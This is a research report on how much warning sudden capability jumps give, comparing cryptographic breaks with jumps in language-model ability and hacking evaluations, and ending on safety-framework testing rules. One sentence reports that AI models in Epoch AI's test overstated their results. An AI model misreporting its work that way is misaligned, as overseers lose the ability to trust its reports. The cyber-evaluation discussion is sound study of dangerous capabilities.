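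Larger HAWK keys remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the original security, but HAWK would then have lost much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, 17 hours later by Qtonic Quantum's count. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks' notice and time to check it, while the public saw a trusted scheme abandoned within a day.

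### Shor's algorithm and the lattice result

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. RSA, then as now one of the most widely used encryption systems, depends on factoring being hard. Experts had believed it was hard since RSA was invented 17 years earlier. The closest precursor, an algorithm by Daniel Simon also from 1994, solved an artificial problem much faster than ordinary computers could.

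Shor's algorithm was at least as large a theoretical advance as the break of SIKE. But in 32 years it has not broken any RSA key in use, because it needs a large, reliable quantum computer. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks, lists 21 as the largest number factored with the algorithm on real hardware. RSA keys in common use are more than 600 digits long.

When a capability depends on better hardware, outsiders can track the hardware's progress, but new ideas can shorten the wait. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million noisy qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney's 2025 estimate was under one million. Someone tracking only the growth of quantum computers would have missed this twentyfold reduction in the number of qubits required.

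The replacements for RSA include systems that use *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an AI model, for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new standards. Cryptographers had believed these problems were much harder. The algorithm is quasi-polynomial, like the 2013 method for discrete logarithms. For a fixed number of components, its running time is about n^(O(log n)), where n measures the size of each component.

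The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, had two weeks to study the findings before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack would need far more computation to break the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards than previously known attacks, which are already infeasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The speed-up appears as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256 and increase security by adding components.

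CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but considers it an open question whether this will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. The 2013 case is a reason for caution because an estimate of "no impact" lasted only months. However, the 2013 methods were already setting records on ordinary machines when that estimate appeared, while the lattice attack would need both an enormous improvement and a quantum computer. After assessing the findings, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

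### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

An idea can also overturn an old belief without having any practical use on any machine. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be made true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

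OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an AI-generated proof. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The fraction log log n / √log n eventually shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to one, the exponent is still n at 65,536 variables and falls to n/2 only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77.

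The actual algorithm is even less practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. On any input that fits in a computer, the algorithm is therefore no faster than brute force and slower than better existing methods.

The result could still matter indirectly. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and the idea spread to cryptography in about a month. CIRG mentions attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, but reports no threat to systems in use. Fortnow notes that the algorithm offers nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and that results that assumed the hypothesis may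 still be true.

### RSA records from better engineering

The RSA records of 2026 look like another sudden advance. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). On 19 September, Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number (*RSA-896*, 2026). He had found them with Claude, using idle graphics processors (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

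Both men used a known method, the general number field sieve, whose running time has the form L(1/3) given above, with c about 1.92. By that formula, going from 829 to 896 bits takes about 6.7 times as much work. Six and a half years of ordinary hardware progress could supply most of the extra computing power. The records came suddenly because people had not adapted the software to the new chips, and AI agents made adapting it much easier.

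This resembles the unusually large ships and guns in the AI Impacts survey, which became possible well before anyone built them. Such jumps are easier to anticipate than a new mathematical idea, because an observer can calculate what existing hardware would achieve if someone used it well. By the same formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times the work of the 896-bit record, and breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times the work. People who still rely on 1,024-bit keys should therefore expect well-funded attackers to break them.

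New ideas can make cryptographic attacks cheaper. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure.

### Whether anyone can use the idea at once

How much warning an idea gives depends on whether existing hardware and systems can exploit it immediately, and has little to do with how surprising it is. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned a belief that had lasted 27 years but broke nothing, while the attack on HAWK used one overlooked symmetry and produced working keys within days.

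| Case | What the idea needed to work | Lag from idea to working attack | Use of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithms, 2013 | Ordinary computers | Weeks for records, about a year for a proposed curve | Mostly experimental |
| SIKE, 2022 | One laptop | None after publication | Trials only |
| HAWK, 2026 | One server, for the smallest keys | Within the 60 hours of work | None |
| Shor's algorithm, 1994 | A large quantum computer | More than 32 years so far | Worldwide |
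| Lattice result, 2026 | A quantum computer and a far better version of the attack | Unknown | Widespread and growing |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 2026 | Inputs too large for any computer | No practical use yet | Not applicable |

The model at the start of this report assumed that every large idea takes effect at once. The cases above suggest dividing ideas into two groups. If ideas arrive at random at rate r and a share q of them need nothing further, the immediately usable ones arrive at rate qr. When one such idea is enough to cross the buffer, the chance of crossing it between tests is

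1 − exp(−qrT)

If a large idea arrives every two years on average and a developer tests every six months, the chance that at least one immediately usable idea arrives between tests is 22.1% when all large ideas are usable at once. If only half are, the chance falls to 11.8%, the same reduction the developer would get by testing twice as often. The table has too few cases, and is too skewed toward famous ones, to estimate q, the share of large ideas that are usable at once.

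The value of q also changes over time. When someone builds a large enough quantum computer, Shor's algorithm will move from the group of attacks that need new hardware to the group that can run on existing hardware, and so would any other attack that needs the same machine. For AI developers, q rises as their clusters grow, because fewer new ideas then need more chips than the developers have.

AI techniques that work without retraining are most like the attack on SIKE, because anyone with access to a model can try them immediately. A new network design is more like Shor's algorithm because it can't be used right away, but the wait is much shorter, perhaps the months it takes to train a model with that design.

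### Replacing a standard that people already use

HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody depended on it. Replacing RSA is much slower. NIST asked for quantum-resistant systems in 2016, 22 years after Shor's paper, and published the first standards in 2024. CyberScoop reports that the US government will formally deprecate RSA by 2030, and that NIST officials say staff losses have slowed their part of the work. *Is RSA broken?* gives 2035 as the year when NIST's guidance disallows RSA.

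Replacing a cryptographic algorithm means changing protocols, applications, software, hardware, firmware and infrastructure while keeping them all working (NIST, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, 2025). Replacing ML-KEM would already affect many systems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web servers and browsers support it and that Signal and iMessage use it. He expected the experts to need weeks or months just to work out what the lattice result meant, and he warned that a mistake in a rushed change could expose data.

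Encrypted data adds another delay. An attacker can record messages now and decrypt them when the hardware exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. In the terms used here, if data must stay secret for S years, a safe response requires

R + S < W

where R is the response time and W is the warning time. If a suitable quantum computer is 15 years away and the data must stay secret for ten, only five years remain to replace the encryption. Signatures are less urgent, because a forger who gets the hardware later cannot go back and deceive someone today.

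Organizations can respond faster under pressure. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they were restricting access to the findings. The companies also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, less than seven months after the statement. This was possible partly because the replacement standards already existed and the new weaknesses did not affect them. If the findings had also broken the replacements, the response would have required designing and reviewing new standards, which took NIST eight years the first time.

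CIRG advises preparing for that possibility by combining systems that rely on different mathematics, making each one easy to replace, and standardising more alternatives even if they are less efficient. These measures work without anyone predicting the next idea. In Google and Cloudflare's trial of SIKE, for example, users would have remained protected even if someone had announced the break while it was running.

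### Whether AI makes ideas arrive faster

Several discoveries in 2026 suggest that AI has increased the rate of new ideas in mathematics and cryptography. OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later and presented an algorithm that an internal model had found on 16 October without human input. Two companies' models had refuted, within weeks of each other, a hypothesis that people had failed to refute for 27 years. Similarly, a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

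Researchers have made near-simultaneous discoveries before. In February 2013 a team in Dublin set its discrete logarithm record eight days after Joux, using methods it had developed independently, and another pair of researchers was already working on an attack like the one that broke SIKE. People who read the same papers often reach the same next step at about the same time. But the models made their near-simultaneous discoveries on problems that experts had long failed to solve, and at low cost. The model that refuted the hypothesis produced 14 million tokens (pieces of text) to find the core algorithm. Another of Anthropic's cryptographic results took a billion tokens and about $100,000. At the same cost per token, the core algorithm would have cost about $1,400, though this rough comparison is between different models and leaves out failed attempts.

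In July 2026, researchers released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in the benchmark's easier tier and six to 12 full-strength schemes in its harder tier. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

How much the rate has risen is harder to measure because companies mostly publish their successes. CIRG asks them to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put in. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a system has survived a serious attack by AI or whether nobody has tried to break it with AI.

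An AI model can also pick up a field's belief that something is impossible. When an Anthropic researcher asked Claude to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude at first replied that there was nothing easy to find. It found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best only after repeated instructions to look for something new. If models often respond this way, better instructions alone could produce several new ideas at about the same time.

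AI research itself seems harder to automate. Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models also overstated their results.

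Faster and clearer feedback probably explains part of the difference. A computer can check a proof line by line or test whether an attack on HAWK recovers the key, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. Testing a new training method requires a slow, costly experiment with noisy results, and the method's effect may change with the size of the model. Epoch AI compared the models with only one human invention, so its test can't measure how often AI would find smaller or different kinds of improvements. Still, the test is direct evidence against assuming that success in mathematics carries over to AI research.

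The consequences for warning time would be large if it did carry over. In the example above, where half of the large ideas are usable at once, the chance of crossing the buffer between tests was 11.8%. If AI made large ideas four times as frequent, that chance would rise to 39.3%.

People would also have to recognise the ideas. Claude took a week to find the attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. Delaying an alert until such a result is verified would shorten the warning by the same amount. Verification is much faster when a computer can check the proof or when the attack recovers an actual key.

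### How closely AI capability resembles cryptography

Cryptography defines a break exactly: the attacker recovers the key in a feasible number of steps, and anyone can verify the result. AI capabilities have no such test, because whether a model can, for example, coach a novice through making a weapon depends on the novice, the weapon and how much help counts as coaching. Warnings about AI are therefore easier to dispute, and a capability could arrive some time before experts agree that it has.

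Cryptographic systems are also unusually fragile. SIKE and the smallest HAWK keys were each broken by one mathematical connection, because the security of each depended entirely on a single problem. An AI system needs many skills to carry out a long attack, and a new idea rarely improves all of them equally. These cases therefore probably exaggerate how large a typical jump in general ability would be and how quickly it would take effect.

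Some parts of cryptography have something like a safety buffer. Ciphers such as AES scramble data in repeated rounds, and researchers practise on versions with fewer rounds. The best attacks on AES-128 reach seven of its ten rounds, and Claude made the seven-round attack faster but did not extend it to an eighth. Claude also reduced the data required to attack 13 rounds of another cipher, LEA, from 2^98 pairs of messages to under 2^30 messages, but the attack still covers only 13 of the full cipher's 24 rounds. AI developers could look for equivalents, such as easier versions of a dangerous task, but they have nothing like a round count for measuring how much distance is left.

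The comparison is closest when the dangerous capability is code-breaking itself. A model's skill can improve steadily on a benchmark such as CryptanalysisBench, where a developer can track it, but the harm depends on which systems the model breaks. A slightly better model might find a flaw in a candidate cipher that nobody uses or in one that protects most of the internet, and the developer could not predict which from its benchmark score.

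## AI models that rose above the trend

We need a measured trend to tell a jump in language models' capabilities from ordinary progress. We could recognize the attack on SIKE as a jump without one, because a cipher is either broken or intact. The two language model jumps with the most evidence are the first reasoning models, in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026.

### Reasoning models

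In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model". Earlier chatbots usually began answering immediately, but OpenAI trained o1 to work through a long series of steps first, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out well.

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their training compute, then used the curve to calculate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the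 training compute.

In the MIT estimate described earlier, effective compute grew by a factor of about 8.6 a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 13 months of progress. A system with that gain would have crossed the nine-month buffer in the worked illustration.

Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer reasoning, which uses more computation on each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text when its extended reasoning is switched on. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. It helped most in mathematics and programming, perhaps because a computer can check the answers, which gives a clear training signal. Because breaking into a computer is similarly easy to check and coaching a novice through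 a laboratory procedure is not, an idea of this kind could give much less warning of the first danger than of the second.

The idea had been public for more than two years. In early 2022, Google researchers showed that language models solve more maths problems when prompted to write out their steps. A few months later, another group published STaR, a method for training a model on those of its own written solutions that reached the right answer. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. But plenty of other ideas looked promising in 2022, and no one could have told from these signs how large the gain would be or when it would come.

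Developers then improved reasoning models very quickly. The Decoder reported that OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, four months after releasing o1. Developers could increase reasoning compute this quickly because reasoning training started out small. Epoch AI puts the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored about as well as o1, at roughly $1 million, or 20% of the cost of training its base model. A developer starting there can increase reasoning compute fivefold, without buying many new chips, before it costs as much as the original training. After that, reasoning compute can grow only about as fast as the total supply of compute. The new method therefore produced an initial jump and then a period of unusually fast progress.

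*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the length of hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models emerged. Results from METR, a non-profit that does the same for software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over that period. Neither estimate can separate the effect of reasoning from that of everything else developers improved at the time.

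### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful only for a limited time. At first every model fails, then scores climb, and soon every good model is close to the maximum. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale using *item response theory*, a statistical method for comparing pupils who took different exams.

Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

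score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link them. As a score nears 100%, equal gains in capability raise it by less and less. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, models with capabilities of 150, 160, 170 and 180 score 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%.

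The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced a private version, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. When Anthropic plotted its best models' scores against their dates, the scores lay close to a straight line until Mythos Preview.

To detect acceleration, Anthropic chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The result is the *slope ratio*. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means capability rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

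The ratio depends heavily on where the breakpoint is. Suppose a model is m months ahead of the old trend, t months after the breakpoint. Capability has then risen by t + m months' worth of progress in t months, so the slope ratio is roughly

(t + m) / t

If m is five months, the same jump gives a ratio of 3.5 when the breakpoint is two months earlier and 2 when it is five months earlier. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The highest came from placing the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released only two months before announcing Mythos Preview. The number of months ahead of trend is more useful than the ratio for judging a safety buffer.

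### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described its benchmark results as a "striking leap". The company withheld the model from general release, mainly because of its hacking skills, and offered it to selected partners for defensive work.

Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend line for its earlier models. That line rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was announced nine days after Mythos Preview and was only 1.0 point above the same line, or less than one month ahead.

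The estimate for Mythos Preview is imprecise because few benchmarks were hard enough to test it properly. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the model's score varied widely. The company considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

The evidence on hacking comes from outside the company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within a month of the announcement, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

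*How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May, had instead estimated that Mythos Preview was only about three weeks ahead of the trend in hacking and no better than GPT-5.5. The strongest evidence came from CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

Two differences explain most of the disagreement. Anthropic had given some testers an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and gave its partners a much stronger version in April. CyberGym also seems to have had little room left for higher scores, though the sceptical analysis assumes it had plenty. Epoch AI found that some of its tasks are too poorly specified to solve fairly, and suspects that the best models were already near the highest achievable score. If so, a large gap in capability would produce a small gap in scores, as it does at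 the top of the invented benchmark. The newer, harder tests that Epoch AI was able to include in June showed a large gap.

The seven months apply mainly to writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. When Anthropic earlier asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and exploited them, though in a test version of the browser without some of its usual defences.

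Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but these organisations were also spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software that AI tools had already scanned.

### Possible causes

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic has not publicly disclosed what the advances were, although it gave external reviewers more detail. It admits that this is the evidence it is least able to support in public.

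The system card also argues that AI assistance would have been too weak to double the rate of progress. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic calculates that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Staff also made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or that a person had specified the approach.

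Mythos Preview's size would also explain the jump. *Claude Mythos #3*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the model is bigger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it should benefit from its size as well as from the passage of time. On this account, progress at a given size continued as usual, and the trend broke because Anthropic became able to train a model this large usefully. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released at almost the same time, stayed close to the old trend line, which fits this explanation well.

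The two explanations are compatible, because Anthropic's undisclosed research may have been what made the larger model work. As the discussion of training data noted, many new methods matter mainly because they make large training runs possible. If that happened here, the jump came from both an idea and scaling, and an outsider who knew only how many chips Anthropic had could not have predicted when it would happen.

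Some of the jump was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Its models had usually scored below OpenAI's on the public index, so they needed a larger improvement than usual to reach the front. *How good is Mythos?* estimated the model's score on Epoch AI's public scale and compared it with the trend in the best models from every company. Mythos was one to two months ahead of that trend, instead of five or more. Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but thinks the trend in Anthropic's own models is the right one for forecasting them. If Claude models had a persistent weakness on these benchmarks and suddenly lost it, something about Anthropic's methods had changed.

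The better comparison depends on who is relying on the warning. A government that watches the whole industry was surprised by one or two months of general progress, while Anthropic's staff, who have to set safety buffers for its models, were surprised by about five months. But catching up can't explain the result in hacking, because Epoch AI's cyber index covers models from several companies.

Flaws in the benchmarks probably inflated the general result a little. OpenAI had found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, which suggests that a model solving them honestly would score no more than about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. It may have seen some of the answers in training, although Anthropic concludes that memorisation was not the main reason for its improvement on such tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with fewer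 known faults, the model was about three months ahead of the trend.

How far a model appears to be above the trend also depends on the date assigned to it. *How good is Mythos?* dated other models from their general release, but dated Mythos Preview from its announcement because it had no general release. If Anthropic had announced the same model three months later, its apparent lead over the trend would have been three months shorter.

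Chance is harder to rule out for the general index than for hacking. Anthropic's line on the index passed through only eight models, and people pay most attention to the one that stands out. In hacking, models from two companies rose above the trend within a month of each other. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A dangerous skill can therefore jump at several companies at once without any of them training for it.

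Later scores suggest that the general jump did not start a lasting acceleration. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview at about 160 to 161.5 on the public index in April. By mid-September the leader was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is a gain of 10 to 13 points a year, no faster than Anthropic's earlier trend, though the two scales differ somewhat. At 4.3 times the earlier pace, the leader would have gained about 26 points over the same period instead of about 5.

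### Notice inside and outside the company

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Results during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use to check that the model would not damage the company's systems.

The public officially learned of the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Under the definition used here, the warning time was negative for nearly everyone outside Anthropic, because the capability existed before they knew about it. A few outsiders knew earlier, because METR, Epoch AI and some government bodies tested the model before the announcement.

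The date when attackers can use such a model matters more to potential victims. *How good is Mythos?* found that within four weeks of the announcement, GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, matched Mythos Preview on the tests both had taken. Those results were for the early version. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were six to ten months behind the best models in hacking. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI warns that this does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

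A model can also become more dangerous after testers have examined it. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed a harder one. A later version of the same model completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder one in 3 of 10, an improvement that testing only new models would have missed.

### Partial scores before the first success

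AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the easier simulation, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The network had known weaknesses and no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, so counting completed attacks would have given no earlier trend to extend. But Opus 4.6 had already completed 16 steps on average and 28 in its best attempt, compared with an average of 22 for Mythos Preview.

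A forecast from those partial scores would have given a clear warning. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 completed steps implies a 95.3% success rate per step and a 22% chance of completing all 32. Opus 4.6 would then have been likely to finish at least once in ten attempts, but it never did. The same calculation gives Mythos Preview a 46% chance per attempt, while its actual rate was 30%. The forecast overestimated both models, perhaps because the later steps are harder than average, but a tester who used it would not have been surprised in April.

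Scores on other hacking tests had also been climbing. Mowshowitz quotes the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who notes that results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months.

The partial scores still gave little warning time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and 19 days later it was internally using Mythos Preview, which could finish the attack. Anyone who began testing Opus 4.6 on its release date therefore had less than three weeks to recognise the warning.

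### A harder network

AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

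The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful control, but a real attacker would face defenders and usually the developer's safeguards. Even so, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

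Other tests show GPT-5.6 Sol was not as far behind as its record on Zero Energy suggests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the two models on a range of tasks. The table shows those results beside AISI's.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| | **Claude Opus 4.6** | **Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested** |
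| The Last Ones, completed attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| | **GPT-5.6 Sol** | **GPT-6 Astra** |
| Zero Energy, successful runs | None | All 11 completed runs |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Flaws in real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Flaws in real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Flaws in real systems, hardest tier | 0% | 0% |

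These are large gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already succeeding at a substantial share of the easier work. On the public general index, GPT-6 Astra was only four points ahead of it, which is between three and four months of progress at the pace of Anthropic's old trend line. So a modest general gain came with a change from complete failure to complete success on one demanding test. Such a test has a very high steepness in the index's formula, so it is useful for confirming that a capability has arrived but provides little warning beforehand.

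The scores on the multi-stage attack scenarios also form a rough trend. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher, at 59%. A tester who had followed this benchmark would have expected models to get better at hacking within months, but probably not by that much.

This time the public had an official warning. While GPT-6 Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the announcement on early internal test results, so outsiders' warning again depended on what the developer chose to tell them.

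### What forecasters expected

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They raised this figure to about 75% in July, after more data came in.

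On 2 April, five days before the Mythos announcement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed direction in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and brought forward their forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Both now thought that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to be able to complete, from three years of human work to one.

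The forecasters had responded to the public trend before they could see Mythos Preview, the model that exceeded it. Anthropic had by then been using the model for more than five weeks. Its announcement did not lead to a second large revision. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. By then they had added other kinds of evidence, including companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

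The large revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast at the start of the year.

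All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. His expected date moved at least a year earlier in under three months. A company or government that had planned around his August forecast would have lost more preparation time to this revision than to Mythos Preview, which was five to seven months ahead of its trends.

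The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR's range runs from a slight acceleration to a tripling. The public index rose at its ordinary rate between April and September, which doesn't support a doubling. But that period ended two months before the forecast was revised, and the index averages over skills that may have little to do with AI research. In April, Anthropic concluded that AI was not yet doubling its rate of progress, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. If METR is right, most of the change happened within the following seven months, and the company's employees were best placed to measure it.

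## When safety frameworks require testing

A company's employees can notice a jump in capability only if they test for it. Company policies, and more recently some laws, determine when they must test. A sudden algorithmic gain would trigger a test immediately under some of these rules and only months later under others.

### Anthropic's fixed intervals

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements that developers make after the main training run. At the historical pace described earlier, effective compute takes nearly eight months to grow fourfold, so the three-month rule would usually trigger a test first. The fourfold rule would matter only if progress suddenly sped up.

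In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule to require a full assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic said the earlier three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Staff instead had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change a model's results.

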